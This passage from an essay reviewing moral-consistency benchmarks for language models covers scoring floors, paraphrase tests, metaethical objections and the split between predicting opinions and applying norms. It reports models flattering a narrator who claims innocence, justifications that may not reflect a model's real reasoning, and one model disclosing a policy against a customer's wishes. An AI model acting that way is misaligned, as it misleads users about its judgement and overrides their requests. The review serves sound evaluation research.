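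Libert and colleagues call their conditions a "floor" for this reason. The conditions do exclude a model that ignores the facts. The settled cases favour each option equally often, so a model that always picks the same one is right half the time and scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a milder form of this fault. It sometimes chose to disclose the data policy even after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked for the link, and it chose correctly in only about 72% of the settled cases. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to raise the score might encourage rigid rule-following, and they recommend using the score only for evaluation.

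Making a model more consistent can make it worse. Suppose that lying to hide an affair is wrong, and that we ask models about such a lie in five different wordings. A model that permits the lie in two of the wordings is inconsistent, but it is wrong less often than a model that permits it in all five. Anyone who trains a model for consistency therefore needs some reason to think it will settle on the right verdict.

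Snoswell and colleagues require verdicts to be reasonable, which would exclude the model that rejects Roma applicants. This requirement also means accepting that extreme cases have right answers, an exception they allow. A builder can rule out ethnic discrimination without having an answer about the husband's lie.

### When a verdict should change

A change of verdict is a fault only if nothing morally relevant has changed. A change in point of view may be relevant, unlike a change in the weather. When the husband tells the story himself, a reader may suspect that he has left something out, and a model may reasonably judge him more harshly for that reason. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the question. The original stories ask "Am I the asshole?" and the first-person retellings ask "Am I at fault?" These can have different answers, because a person can behave obnoxiously in a quarrel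 that someone else caused. Some of the 24.3% may therefore be reasonable.

They do separate changes that don't alter the dilemma from added remarks that could justify a new verdict. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, but "I don't think I did anything wrong here" is hardly evidence of anything. Yet adding the second remark to a story about a man who questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea led three of the four models to switch from blaming nobody to blaming him, the narrator.

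A model's verdict shouldn't depend on wording, even in contested cases where human judges also waver. The husband cannot know that another phrasing would have produced the opposite advice. Random variation is also a poor way to express uncertainty. If a model is uncertain about the lie and returns "forbidden" to 60% of the people who ask and the opposite to the rest, all of them get a confident answer. It could instead label the question as contested for everyone, or always refer it to a person. Libert and colleagues count consistent deferral as decisive, so a model can be both uncertain and consistent.

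A steerable model may look inconsistent when it is answering from different perspectives, so the tester should compare answers given from the same perspective, as Nokhiz and colleagues do. The tester also has to distinguish a request for a perspective from a hint about the answer the user wants. If a husband writes that he did nothing wrong and the model judges him more leniently as a result, it is flattering him, because he didn't ask for a lenient judge.

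Finally, most tests describe a case in a few sentences that already pick out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues object that this leaves the model almost nothing to work out. A model might judge every paraphrase of "he lied to spare her feelings" the same way and still fail to notice the lie when reading a year of the couple's messages.

### Do moral benchmarks assume moral facts?

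LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that nobody can build a benchmark for whether a system is ethical. A benchmark compares a model's outputs with correct answers, so a moral benchmark assumes that moral facts exist and that people can know them. Expressivists and nihilists, among others, deny this. If they are right, a high score shows only that the model agrees with the people who supplied the labels. A company would mislead its customers if it advertised its self-driving car as ethical because the car's choices matched the answers on Moral Machine. LaCroix and Luccioni want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

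This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as a measure of how ethical a system is, but it is less convincing as a proof that moral benchmarks are impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves say that each theory about the nature of ethics has its own standard for benchmarking. For example, someone who thinks morality consists of social conventions could test whether a model follows those conventions.

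Consistency tests avoid part of the objection, since a tester doesn't have to believe in moral facts to find that a model gives opposite verdicts on the same lie. She still has to judge which cases are relevantly alike, but she can base that judgement on the stated values of the people who will use the model. LaCroix and Luccioni's other objection, that no fixed test covers all the rare situations a system will meet, applies to consistency tests too, since a model that passes with five wordings of a case may reverse its verdict on a sixth.

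### Predicting opinions and applying norms

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that moral models need testing but think existing evaluations cover only half of what matters. Most address what the paper calls the moral value problem, which is to predict how a population's judgements on a question would divide. The other half is the moral norm problem, which is to take a moral theory and produce a verdict and a valid argument for it, based on the theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. A model can solve either problem without solving the other.

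Researchers often use tests of the first kind to support claims about the second. A psychological questionnaire may show that a model treats harm as important, but that isn't enough to predict its verdicts. Utilitarians and Kantians both care about harm, but a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means even if that would reduce the total harm. Kierans and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues in which models answered consistently within a questionnaire about abstract values and within a set of concrete cases, but their answers to one conflicted with their answers to the other. Kierans and colleagues want experts to record what each major theory requires in many situations, so that researchers can test models against a shared standard.

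Such tests would examine logical consistency in detail without requiring anyone to decide which theory is true. They would suit theories with definite rules better than Ross's, which leaves the weighing of duties to judgement. A valid argument may also have played no part in producing the verdict, since a model could pick its verdict because of the wording and then write the argument afterwards. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether models' justifications were the real basis of their judgements.
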